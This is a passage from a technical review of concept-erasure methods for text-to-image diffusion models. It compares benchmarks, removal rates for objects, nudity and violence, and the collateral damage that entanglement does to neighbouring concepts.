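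Concepts are also broad for different reasons. "Vehicle" has many subtypes, each with its own name and shape. Nudity has a fairly definite look, but people can ask for it in many ways, often without mentioning it. Violence has no fixed appearance, since a picture of a riot looks almost nothing like a picture of a bruised face.

### A class and its members

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE to test what happens to a target's subtypes and variants. They sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 classes and combined each object with three sizes, three colours and three materials. This gave 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car" (1 with no attributes, 9 with one, 27 with two and 27 with three). They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE, MACE, SPM, AdvUnlearn and RECE, a closed-form method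 like UCE. At four images per prompt, each model generated 20,224 images.

In one test, researchers erased a whole class by name and then asked for pictures of its members. A classifier sorted the pictures into the 11 classes. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still showed the erased class, with the lowest and highest results among the six methods.

| Erased class | Unedited model | After erasure |
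|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96 | 92–95 |
| Furniture | 97 | 89–97 |
| Animal | 93 | 90–95 |
| Outdoor | 91 | 89–93 |
| Food | 94 | 88–94 |
| Appliance | 91 | 88–91 |
| Sports | 88 | 81–85 |
| Electronic | 86 | 79–81 |
| Accessory | 92 | 75–82 |
| Kitchen | 95 | 59–66 |
| Indoor | 86 | 57–62 |

In seven of the 11 classes, the rate stayed above 80 per cent with every method. The best method removed about 4 per cent of the vehicles. The edits did work when the prompt used the erased word itself. A prompt for "food" no longer produced food, but "a large pizza" still produced a pizza.

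Erasing "vehicle" with UCE or ESD can leave "car" intact because neither method uses the fact that a car is a vehicle. UCE's equation redirects the embedding of "vehicle" and leaves the embedding of "car" alone, and ESD trains on the prompt "vehicle" but not on prompts for cars.

Rates for kitchen and indoor objects fell furthest, but the methods still removed only 28 to 38 per cent. One possible reason is that "kitchen" and "indoor" name settings. An edit could remove the worktop behind a fork but leave the fork, and the classifier might then stop labelling the picture "kitchen". This can't be the whole explanation, because "outdoor" also names a setting and its rate hardly changed.

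Erasure works much better when the target is the object itself. With a single object as the target, the six methods cut the average rate at which it appeared across all 64 prompts from 93 per cent to between 23 and 34 per cent, a relative reduction of 63 to 75 per cent. The remaining appearances came mostly from prompts that added attributes to the object's name, and the object appeared more often as more attributes were added. For example, after "bird" was erased, a model could still draw a red bird.

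Saha and colleagues then erased all 63 variants of "couch", such as "red couch" and "large couch", either in one edit or one after another. The models edited all at once still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another further reduced how often they drew one, although models edited with RECE or MACE still produced something like a couch. None of the models drew a teddy bear after its variants were erased one by one.

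The team don't explain the difference. It may be that a single edit has to meet every requirement with the same weights, whereas a long series of edits can move the weights much further in total. If so, part of the gain could come from general damage to the model, which the comparison wouldn't detect because it measures only how often the target appears. There is some reason for worry, because when Zhang and colleagues erased six of the *UnlearnCanvas* styles in sequence, UCE's average retain accuracy fell from 81 to 29 per cent at the second request.

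Even single edits had side effects in SEE. They reduced how often the model drew objects outside the target, from 92 per cent of the time to between 53 and 67 per cent. When a prompt paired an erased object with a retained one, such as a large couch with a donut, the retained object took on the erased object's attribute in 52 to 61 per cent of images, up from 35 per cent before the edit.

### Easy and hard objects

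Saha and colleagues also list the objects that were easiest and hardest to erase. Forks, beds and toasters come out as easy, and cars, couches and teddy bears as hard. After UCE, the rate was 9.5 per cent for forks and 34.5 per cent for cars, which looks like a nearly fourfold difference. But the unedited model drew a recognisable fork, bed or toaster only about 38 per cent of the time. These are the shares removed, in per cent:

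| | Fork | Bed | Toaster | Car | Couch | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited rate | 37 | 38 | 38 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| UCE | 75 | 73 | 71 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| RECE | 65 | 65 | 65 | 29 | 26 | 25 |
| MACE | 58 | 57 | 55 | 36 | 24 | 21 |
| SPM | 43 | 41 | 29 | 15 | 13 | 12 |

Correcting for baselines removes most of the difference for UCE, which left 25 per cent of the original forks and 36 per cent of the original cars. A large gap remains for SPM, which left 57 and 85 per cent, and for RECE and MACE. All four methods still left a larger share of cars than forks, so baselines don't fully explain the difference.

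The list is still poor evidence about spread. The team picked the objects with the three lowest and three highest rates after erasure, which favours objects the unedited model seldom draws. An object with a high baseline and a large share removed would never make the list. The order of the list doesn't match spread well either. Beds and couches come in a similar variety of shapes and materials, yet they are at opposite ends, and a teddy bear has a more standard look than either.

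Comparing proper and common nouns might test spread better, because a proper noun refers to one thing. Fuchi and Takagi (2024) tried both in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*. Their method changes only the text encoder. It takes four pictures of the target and, in under ten seconds, trains the encoder so that the model gets worse at reconstructing them. Their method, ESD, UCE and SPM all erased the Eiffel Tower. The results for the banana were less clear, as SPM hardly succeeded. Fuchi and Takagi also trained their own method for five passes through the images for common nouns, compared with four for proper nouns. They attribute the difficulty to how often common nouns occur in the training data, which is an alternative explanation to spread, and a handful of pictures is too little evidence to decide between the two.

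### Targets that are too narrow

If erasing a broad name misses members of the class, a developer might name the specific target instead, but this can erase too much. In SEE, every method that erased "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by erasing combinations of a style and an object. If the target is a dog in the style of Van Gogh, the edited model should still draw a cat in that style and a dog in the style of Picasso. All figures in the table are percentages. "Erased" is the unlearn accuracy for the combination, and the other columns show how often the model still drew what it should.

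| Method | Erased | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91 | 5 | 15 | 84 |
| UCE | 76 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| EraseDiff | 71 | 35 | 26 | 52 |
| Scissorhands | 55 | 14 | 24 | 84 |
| CA | 48 | 10 | 56 | 82 |
| SPM | 46 | 41 | 36 | 68 |
| FMN | 45 | 69 | 63 | 83 |
| SalUn | 42 | 62 | 71 | 87 |
| SEOT | 29 | 45 | 54 | 85 |

ESD erased the combination in 91 per cent of images, but did so by erasing nearly all of the style and most of the object. It still handled unrelated prompts well, so the model as a whole wasn't broken. No method scored above 50 per cent on erasing the combination and on preserving both kinds of neighbour at once. FMN and SalUn preserved the neighbours best but failed to erase the combination more than half the time.

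Zhang and colleagues suspect that ESD does so badly on the neighbours because it works from a single prompt, which doesn't specify where the target ends. The training goal is consistent with this. The direction that ESD reverses, here the one for "dogs in Van Gogh style", contains everything that makes a picture look like a dog and everything that makes it look like a Van Gogh, and the formula has no term that isolates the overlap.

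Averaged over the nine methods, unlearn accuracy was 82 per cent for styles, 70 for objects and 56 for combinations. The team also write that combinations are over 20 points harder to erase than single styles or objects, but the gap between objects and combinations is only about 14 points. CA and SEOT scored slightly higher on combinations than on objects.

An edit that targets "vehicle" erases too little, and one that targets "a dog in Van Gogh's style" erases too much. A celebrity's name avoids both problems because it refers to one person with one face. It has no subtypes for the edit to miss and is not part of a larger concept that the edit could damage by accident, though the edit can still affect other people who look or sound similar.

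### Why explicit content resists

Nudity and violence have no such name. Moon and colleagues suspected that the number of words was the cause, and *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea. It divides targets into general concepts, which concern everyone, and specific concepts, which matter to a particular person or company. The general concepts are nudity and "harm", which includes violence, suicide, hate, harassment and blood. The specific concepts are celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles.

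Many prompts in older collections such as I2P rarely produce anything explicit, even in an unedited model. To deal with this baseline problem in their benchmark, Ren and colleagues generated five images from each prompt and, for their main tests, kept only prompts for which at least four were harmful or explicit. This left 991 prompts for harm and 1,539 for nudity, with detection rates of 77 and 81 per cent before any edit. Here are the shares removed by six of their ten methods, in per cent. Art styles are missing because the team scored them by similarity, not detection rate.

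| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 65 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
| UCE | 30 | 87 | >99 | 98 | 89 |
| ESD | 34 | 85 | 98 | 99 | 91 |
| SLD | 59 | 49 | >99 | 92 | 91 |
| SPM | 0 | 1 | 96 | 88 | 46 |
| FMN | 6 | 1 | 68 | 86 | 25 |

Eight of the ten methods did worst on harm or nudity. The clearest exception was SEGA, which steers the image during generation. It removed 78 per cent of harm but less than 8 per cent of celebrities, characters and objects.

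Ren and colleagues conjecture that general concepts are hard to erase because the prompts for them are too diverse and implicit. A method like ESD accepts a limited number of tokens as its target, and no short list can cover the vocabulary of harm. The explanation fits nudity rather badly, though. Nudity also has an enormous vocabulary, yet ESD, UCE and MACE removed 85 to 95 per cent of nudity, about the same share as for ordinary objects. If the number of wordings were the main obstacle, the removal rates for nudity and harm should have been closer.

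How much nudity an edit appears to remove depends heavily on what the detector counts as nudity. Ren and colleagues used NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and found that UCE removed 87 per cent. Moon and colleagues used Q16, which applies a broader standard, and found that UCE removed nothing. The prompts and edits also differed, so the detector can't account for the whole gap. Still, exposed body parts are a much narrower target than everything a viewer might find indecent.

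Harm was again hard to erase on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, where the best of five methods removed 27 per cent of it. But the division between general and specific concepts was less clear, because ESD and SPM removed none of the copyrighted characters, and SLD removed 4 per cent of them compared with 39 per cent of nudity.

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on wording. The researchers used four collections of prompts to generate 8,015 images with an unedited model, and three people labelled each image for nudity, violence and horror. One collection, taken from the message board 4chan, consisted entirely of highly toxic sentences, yet it produced the smallest share of unsafe images, 23 per cent. I2P, where under 2 per cent of the prompts were highly toxic, produced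 41 per cent. Many of the 4chan sentences express an opinion and describe nothing that a model could draw, while a mild description of a scene can lead to a disturbing picture. A list of offensive words is therefore a bad guide to what needs to be erased.

They also measured how well a single word covers a whole theme. They ran prompts about related words while using a negative prompt, which steers each denoising step away from a chosen word. Steering away from "nudity" removed all the unsafe images for "nudity" and "seductive", 80 per cent for "sex" and 60 per cent for "genitalia". Steering away from "violence" removed between 39 per cent (for "blood") and 100 per cent (for "violence" itself). Steering away from "horror" removed only 56 per cent for "horror" itself and 5 per cent for "human flesh". The average removal across the words tested in each theme was 85 per cent for nudity, 74 per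 cent for violence and 57 per cent for horror.

Judging by the percentages, there were at most about 20 images per word, so the individual figures are rough, but their order is still informative. Nudity has many wordings, but one word covers most of them, presumably because they lead to similar pictures. No single word does that for horror. Whether the words lead to the same kind of image seems to matter more than how many words there are.

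### Whether wider coverage helps

Listing more keywords for a concept may help when an edit misses part of it. Chen and colleagues tested this with a short and a long list for each theme. For nudity, the short list was the word "nudity", and the long list added "sex", "seductive" and "genitalia". The lists for violence and horror each grew from two words to five. The table shows the percentage removed on the I2P prompts with the short list and then with the long one.

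| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 72 → 64 | 15 → 18 | 7 → 2 |
| ESD-x | 48 → 42 | 35 → 40 | 17 → 17 |
| UCE | 49 → 65 | 41 → 65 | 11 → 5 |
| SPM | 6 → 8 | 12 → 19 | 7 → 10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 82 → 72 | 78 → 94 | 44 → 45 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 94 → 97 | 95 → 99 | 82 → 90 |

Adding keywords helped every method erase violence, and improved UCE by 24 points. For nudity, it made three of the six methods worse, perhaps because the word "nudity" already covers most of the theme and the extra words only dilute the edit. The extra keywords made little difference for horror, except with SLD. Chen and colleagues call horror abstract and dependent on context, because a picture can convey it through mood and atmosphere alone.

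The detector may make horror look harder to erase than it is. On images from the unedited model, it found 95 per cent of the pictures that people had labelled as horror, but its overall score implies that about a quarter of the pictures it flagged weren't horror according to those people. If an edit leaves such pictures unchanged, the detector still counts them as horror.

Combining themes can also make an edit less effective. ESD-u removed 64 per cent of nudity when the target was the long nudity list, but 6 per cent of unsafe images when given all 14 keywords for the three themes at once. The figures aren't directly comparable, since an image in the second test counts as unsafe if any one theme remains, but they show that a longer list doesn't by itself ensure better erasure.

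Some methods also cover a concept by training on images of it. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of training images from 20 to 1,000 per theme, the share of nudity that SalUn removed on I2P rose from 25 to 97 per cent, and the share of violence from 30 to 95. For horror, the share rose only from 4 to 46 per cent, and image quality on ordinary captions fell sharply, with FID rising from 19 to 47. MACE gained almost nothing from the additional images. Its edited model produced about 15 per cent more horror than the original, whether it was trained on 20 images or 1,000.

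In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that older methods treat a concept like violence as one direction, when it consists of several quite different groups of images. Their method, the most direct attempt to cover this variety, finds those groups and gives each its own representative, or prototype.

It starts with 400 prompts that contain the concept and 400 copies that omit it but keep the rest of the scene. The model draws four images from each. CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, turns every image into a vector, and the team subtract the vectors without the concept from those with it. A clustering algorithm sorts the differences into $K$ groups, and the centre of each group becomes a prototype. The generator takes text as input, so the team then train an artificial prompt $p_k$ for each prototype so that CLIP places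 it as close to the prototype as possible.

When a user enters a prompt $c$, the system picks the prototype most similar to it and calls that prototype's prompt $p$. It then adds one term to the usual guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,t)+s\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)]-\beta\,[\epsilon(x_t,p,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)]$$

The last term pushes the image away from the prototype with strength $\beta$. If no prototype is similar enough to the prompt, the system leaves the term out. The team use 16 prototypes for each broad concept, two for each character and one for each style.

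On I2P, the share of images that Q16 flagged as inappropriate fell from 35.6 to 5.2 per cent. The method removed 97 per cent of sexual content, which is as good as the results for many celebrities and styles. It also removed 86 per cent of violence and 76 per cent of shocking content. Harassment had the lowest removal rate, at 69 per cent, but Q16 had flagged only a fifth of those images to begin with, and a few mistaken flags have a large effect on the percentage when the baseline is that low.

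The 16 prototypes may not account for all of this. TRCE, a training-based method that Cai and colleagues count among those covering only part of a broad concept, reached 5.7 per cent on the same prompts and did better than the prototypes on shocking content. The team tested the effect of prototypes more directly by varying their number, $K$, and keeping the rest of the method the same. For both sexual and shocking content, detections fell as $K$ rose from 1 to 16, so covering several groups of images does help, but going beyond 16 brought little further erasure. Images also matched their prompts less well at 16 prototypes than at one, though the match recovered with larger numbers.

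Like SLD, the method doesn't change the model's weights, so it only suppresses the concept. Its results show that a system can recognise and steer away from most of a broad concept during generation, which is easier than removing the concept from the network.

Cai and colleagues looked up the words closest to each prototype. For sexual content, most of the 16 prototypes fall into recognisable groups such as nudity, underwear and artistic photography. For illegal activity, five of the 16 are about graffiti. The prototypes for violence include riots, blood and police, but one is closest to "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff", and another to "bartender" and "waitress". The similarities are weak, so the words only hint at what each prototype contains. If they are accurate, a system that covers everything the model associates with violence will also steer it away from pictures of football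 matches and bars.

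## Overlap with concepts the model should keep

The hard part of erasing a concept is limiting the damage to related ones. For example, after Saha and colleagues erased "cup", accuracy for "wine glass" fell from over 90 per cent to under 50 in every edited model. The usual explanation is entanglement, the degree to which the target and retained concepts share internal representations.

### A worked example

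A little linear algebra shows why sharing matters. Take one matrix $W$ of the kind UCE edits, and let $c$ be the target's embedding, scaled to length one. The developer wants to shift the output for $c$ by a vector $d$, so the change to the matrix must satisfy $\Delta W\,c=d$. The smallest change that does so, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is $\Delta W=dc^T$. A retained concept with unit embedding $n$ then moves as well:

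$$\Delta W\,n=d\,(c^Tn)=r\,d$$

Here $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A neighbour with $r=0.9$ gets 90 per cent of the shift meant for the target, and a neighbour with $r=0.2$ gets 20 per cent.

Now suppose the neighbour must not move at all. The edit can then act only on the part of $c$ that $n$ lacks, which is $c-rn$, and the smallest edit becomes

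$$\Delta W=\frac{d\,(c-rn)^T}{1-r^2},\qquad \|\Delta W\|=\frac{\|d\|}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The first edit has size $\|d\|$. Protecting the neighbour makes the edit 2.29 times as large at $r=0.9$ but only 1.02 times as large at $r=0.2$, and the size grows without limit as $r$ approaches one.

The larger edit can harm unprotected concepts. If $r$ is still 0.9 and a third concept has a cosine of 0.5 with the target and 0.2 with the protected neighbour, the first edit moves that concept by $0.5d$. The second moves it by $(0.5-0.9\times0.2)d/0.19\approx1.68d$, which is further than the target moves.

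A developer can also make $d$ shorter by choosing a destination close to the target, so that everything moves less. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested different destinations for classes from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Synonyms did the least damage to retained concepts, but they also erased the target least. Among the other destinations, close relatives did the least damage, such as one breed of spaniel for another. The same trade-off between erasing the target and sparing other concepts applies to MACE, which, as described earlier, succeeded with a distant destination, "sky", for every object.

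### Where real networks differ

Bui and colleagues found that erasing a concept mainly damages closely related concepts, as the example suggests. They generated 500 images for each of 25 classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment). When they erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, images of the other four dog classes got much worse, while most of the remaining classes hardly changed.

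Cosine similarity doesn't explain two of the results. First, erasing one concept could hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first, although their cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Second, two classes, the oboe and the bell cote (a small housing for church bells), got worse whichever concept the team erased. The unedited model drew these two recognisably only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the others. A small disturbance may be enough to remove a concept that the model has barely learned, however little it has in common with the target.

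The example also describes a single matrix, whereas a diffusion model applies many layers at each of dozens of steps. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) introduces a method based on linear projection in cross-attention, and notes as a limitation that this doesn't make concept representations globally linear. A neighbouring concept that gets 90 per cent of the shift won't necessarily disappear from 90 per cent of pictures, and may still be recognisable in all of them or in none.

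Different prompts for a horse produce different activations, so Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, treat each concept as a region of activation space rather than a single vector. Their coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. To estimate it, they recorded cross-attention activations halfway through generation and counted how many of the target's samples lay close to a sample from a neighbouring concept, where "close" means within the median distance between two of the target's samples. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the estimate was 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

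They then proved a lower limit on the damage:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

$\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and $\gamma$ is the average disturbance to the activations of other concepts. $L$ limits how sharply the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can erase the target completely without disturbing the activations of other concepts.

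The full proof needs a regularity assumption to connect $\kappa$ and $\gamma$, because $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for other concepts. Other concepts could occupy 89 per cent of the dog region even if very few non-dog prompts land there. The formula is therefore better read as a reason to expect a trade-off than as a way to calculate its size.

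Wang and colleagues observed this trade-off when they ran 13 methods on the five targets. None erased more than 90 per cent of the target while keeping more than 80 per cent of its neighbours. The table shows the results for six of the methods, in per cent. Indirect prompts give context without naming the target, such as a jockey at a racetrack for "horse". The unedited model drew the target from 58.7 per cent of these prompts.

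| Method | Target erased when named | Target still drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, kept 18 per cent of the neighbouring concepts. SLD kept more than three times as many and blocked more of the targets, so overlap can't have made most of STEREO's damage unavoidable. Severe damage to neighbours therefore doesn't prove that a target was hard to erase.

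Comparing targets under one method gives a better test of $\kappa$. The share of neighbours that STEREO kept fell in the predicted order, from 32 per cent for castles to 28 for cats, 15 for horses, 14 for bears and 2 for dogs. But four of those five targets are animals with similar values of $\kappa$, so Wang and colleagues added a snake, a fish, a tree, a butterfly and a car, with values from 0.37 to 0.83. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbours kept fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, but only from 65 to 59 per cent.

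Overlap also depends on the model. The coefficient for castles was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, a larger successor. In FLUX, the team found no measurable overlap in the embeddings from one of its text encoders. Yet ESD cut the neighbours of dogs, cats and castles to between 36 and 41 per cent, while leaving at least 95 per cent of unrelated concepts intact. Overlap can therefore arise inside the image network, where the cosine similarity between two words' embeddings wouldn't reveal it.

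### Which neighbours suffer

Concepts can be related in several ways. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench around four of them. It has over 100 concepts and covers objects that look alike (cat and tiger), painters with similar styles, members of one broader class (goldfish and koi), and pairs that go together in speech, such as sun and moon. For each target, the team also tested paraphrases and synonyms such as "kitten". These are the results for objects that look alike, as the percentage of images in which a classifier found what the prompt asked for:

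| Model | Target | Reworded target | Similar concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 87 | 90 | 85 |
| UCE | 42 | 68 | 83 |
| ESD | 25 | 51 | 66 |
| MACE | 16 | 38 | 66 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9 | 39 | 64 |
| Receler | 8 | 20 | 65 |

UCE kept nearly all the similar objects but left almost half of the target. The other four methods lowered the similar objects to about 65 per cent, but varied widely in how much of the target they removed. Receler erased far more than ESD on both the original and the reworded prompts, with practically the same damage to similar objects. At least for these objects, a better method can erase more of the target without doing more damage.

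That advantage didn't carry over to painters. Receler lowered accuracy for similar artists from 69 to 23 per cent, while ESD lowered it to 40 and UCE to 61. Receler also lowered accuracy for members of the same class from 92 to 37 per cent. Erasure even affected concepts that are often mentioned together, such as the sun and the moon, which have little in common besides being round and in the sky. When one of a pair was erased, accuracy for the other fell from 89 per cent to 71 with MACE and 58 with Receler, but only to 86 with UCE.

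A classifier misses some of the harm to retained concepts because it can still label a tiger with misplaced legs as a tiger. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of retained concepts, one from the unedited model and one from a model edited with UCE. People generally preferred the unedited model's pictures for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them, even though UCE had the best scores for retained concepts.

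Sometimes the damaged neighbour belongs to a completely different category. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature, some of the edited models stopped drawing bananas and lemons. The team used ten images per word, and these are the fractions that showed the right thing:

| Prompt | Unedited | UCE | CA | MACE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
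| Lemon | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Yellow bird | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bunny | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stitch | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Colour may explain some of the damage in the table, since MACE's edited model drew a banana in the wrong colour in one example, but it can't explain all of it. Receler did as much damage to Stitch, a blue cartoon alien, as to anything yellow, and ESD spared yellow birds. Moon and colleagues attribute the damage more generally to closeness in CLIP's embedding space, where a Pikachu can be near a lemon and a rabbit for different reasons. They picked the words in the table by hand to illustrate the problem, and with ten images a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 means very little, but the fall from eight bananas to one or two is too large to dismiss.

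Erasing a concept can also damage others with a similar shape. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" and then asked for cameras, which the unedited model drew correctly 93 per cent of the time. The rate was 87 per cent after UCE, 68 after ESD and 40 after Co-Erasing, a method that trains on pictures of the target as well as its name. Li and colleagues' method also uses pictures, but represents them at several scales to separate the gun from features that accompany it. With this method, the model still drew cameras correctly 92 per cent of the time, and an attack that searches for adversarial prompts recovered the gun in only 2 per cent of attempts. Much of the harm to cameras was therefore avoidable. A rifle or a toy pistol would be a harder test, since each has more in common with a gun than its outline.

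### What happens when the edit protects them

The simplest remedy is to add neighbouring concepts to the list that the edit must preserve. Amara and colleagues tried this when erasing "cat", adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals one at a time. Images of the retained animals improved, though some distortions remained, and the model gradually began to generate cats again. Adding unrelated concepts such as a house or a boat didn't prevent the distortions. These results come from example pictures, which show the direction of the effect but not its size.

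Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, give numbers for a similar effect. Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and subtracts part of each cross-attention value during generation. An older method, AdaVD, subtracts along the target's own value vector $t$. CARE first collects the values of $M$ retained concepts as the rows of a matrix $B$ and uses the direction

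$$u=\Big(\tfrac1M B^TB+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that lie along directions important to the retained concepts. A smaller $\lambda$ protects those concepts more. When $\lambda$ is very large, the protection is negligible and the direction is the same as AdaVD's. The result is similar to the vector $c-rn$ in the worked example, except that CARE doesn't enlarge the edit to make up for the parts it shrinks.

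With $\lambda=0.2$, erasing the actor Bruce Lee lowered the CLIP score for his name from about 31 in the unedited model to 17.2. With $\lambda=0.1$ the score was 30.0, so the erasure almost completely failed. Erasure was also weaker when Upman and colleagues protected people closely related to the target. The score was then 22.9 instead of 17.2, because the protected directions included part of what made the target recognisable.

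*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) confines edits to the weights to directions in which the embeddings of retained concepts hardly vary. This rule is stricter than the one in UCE, which weighs erasure against preservation in one sum and so can sacrifice some of each. HOSE applies its rule more strictly in shallow layers, which handle textures and edges, than in deep ones.

Wei, Li and colleagues erased five ImageNet classes separately. Detections fell by 97 per cent for parachutes, 90 for churches and 83 for English springers, but only by 64 for tench, a freshwater fish, and 56 for cassette players. They think the cassette player shares too much with other electronic devices for a projection to isolate it. The side effects are consistent with this, since erasing the cassette player reduced detections of the other four classes by at most 6 points each. An edit that has to preserve the features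 a cassette player shares with a radio will do little harm to other concepts, but the model will also keep much of what it needs to draw a cassette player.

The tench is harder to explain, because it was only weakly erased but erasing it had the worst side effects. Detections of churches and cassette players each fell by 11 per cent, though neither looks like a fish. The team suggest that the edit also suppressed watery backgrounds or repetitive textures, but they didn't measure the overlap to test either explanation. Most of the percentages are multiples of 2.78, which suggests 36 images per class, so a fall of 11 per cent may be only four pictures. The comparison also lists falls in detection without the starting rates, and a low starting rate could make a class look harder or easier to erase than it is.

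Other evidence does suggest that erasing the tench can harm related concepts. When Li and colleagues erased it, accuracy for goldfish fell from 98 per cent to 76 per cent with ESD and 60 per cent with UCE.

### Changing the entanglement itself

In all these comparisons, overlap may not have caused the difference in damage, because the concepts also differ in many other ways, as a dog and a castle do. Earlier unlearning research had a similar problem because it varied either the data to be forgotten, as Kairan Zhao and colleagues did in 2024, or the unlearning algorithm. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept both the same and varied the model.

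The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text, were the material to be erased later. The researchers treated medicine, chemistry and earth science as an adjacent domain and everything else as the retain set.

To vary the entanglement, they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which trains a small set of parameters to specialise in one subject. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Biology articles updated only those parameters. They switched the reserved parameters off for a random tenth of the other articles and trained the whole network as usual on the rest. They trained one model without SGTM and the others with it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training.

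Wybitul and colleagues then checked that this had worked. They passed 1,024 test examples through each model, averaged the final layer's activations over each example and scaled the result to length one, which gave one cloud of points for biology and another for the retain set. The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them, so a lower score means less entanglement. Two other measures of the distance between distributions, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, gave consistent results. More SGTM separated the clouds further, but the biggest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the models were closer to two groups than to an even scale.

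The team then tested three unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the model's loss on biology, concentrating on the words the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU scrambles the activations for biology text and holds those for other text in place. The team ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The retain cost is how much the loss on other text had risen by then.

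| Unlearning method | Retain cost of the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | Clear separation into the same two groups |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times | Error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | One entangled model did as well as the disentangled group |

RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence across all the models, so its factor of four is a very small difference in absolute terms. The adjacent domain was a harder test because none of the methods included training to protect it. There, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model. Weight divergence produced the same order, though with uncertainty, and RMU produced no clear order.

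This is the best evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, because neither the data nor the algorithm can explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that changing how the models were trained may have changed properties other than entanglement. For example, SGTM concentrates biology in a few reserved parameters, so the less entangled models may have been easier to edit partly because their biology was in one place. There was also only one model at each level of SGTM, and the five seeds repeated the unlearning, not the original training. The experiment also did not directly test images, where neighbouring concepts such as dogs and wolves may share much more than biology and history do.

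### Whether distinctive looks help

Celebrities were among the easiest targets to erase in the benchmarks. This fits the idea that overlap makes erasure harder, since famous faces, like company logos, seem distinctive. But a concept that is easy to erase may still be hard to separate from the concepts the model should keep.

Moon and colleagues measured over-erasure by taking the 100 dictionary words closest to each target in CLIP's space and counting how often the model still drew them correctly. After UCE, accuracy for the neighbours of celebrities fell from 0.482 to 0.371, a loss of 23 per cent. The loss was 13 per cent for the neighbours of cartoon characters and under 1 per cent for those of painters. UCE removed less than half of the painters' styles, which could explain the small loss there. But it removed nearly all of the celebrities and the characters, and the celebrities' neighbours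 still lost more. The same was true for all seven methods.

Celebrities may look worse here than they should, because the unedited model drew their neighbours correctly less than half the time, and the oboe and the bell cote suggest that weakly learned concepts are fragile whichever concept is erased. Even so, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if the concepts were cleanly separated. Upman and colleagues plausibly suggest that all identities rely on the model's general knowledge of faces. If so, a face can be unmistakable to a viewer and still share most of its structure with every other face.

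Results for SPM show some of this overlap. When SPM erased Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise changed the most among four retained celebrities, with an FID of 29 between the images before and after. Cruise was the only other man in the group. The FID was 8 for Melania Trump and 9 for Anne Hathaway, but 27 for Marilyn Monroe, so gender doesn't fully explain the differences.

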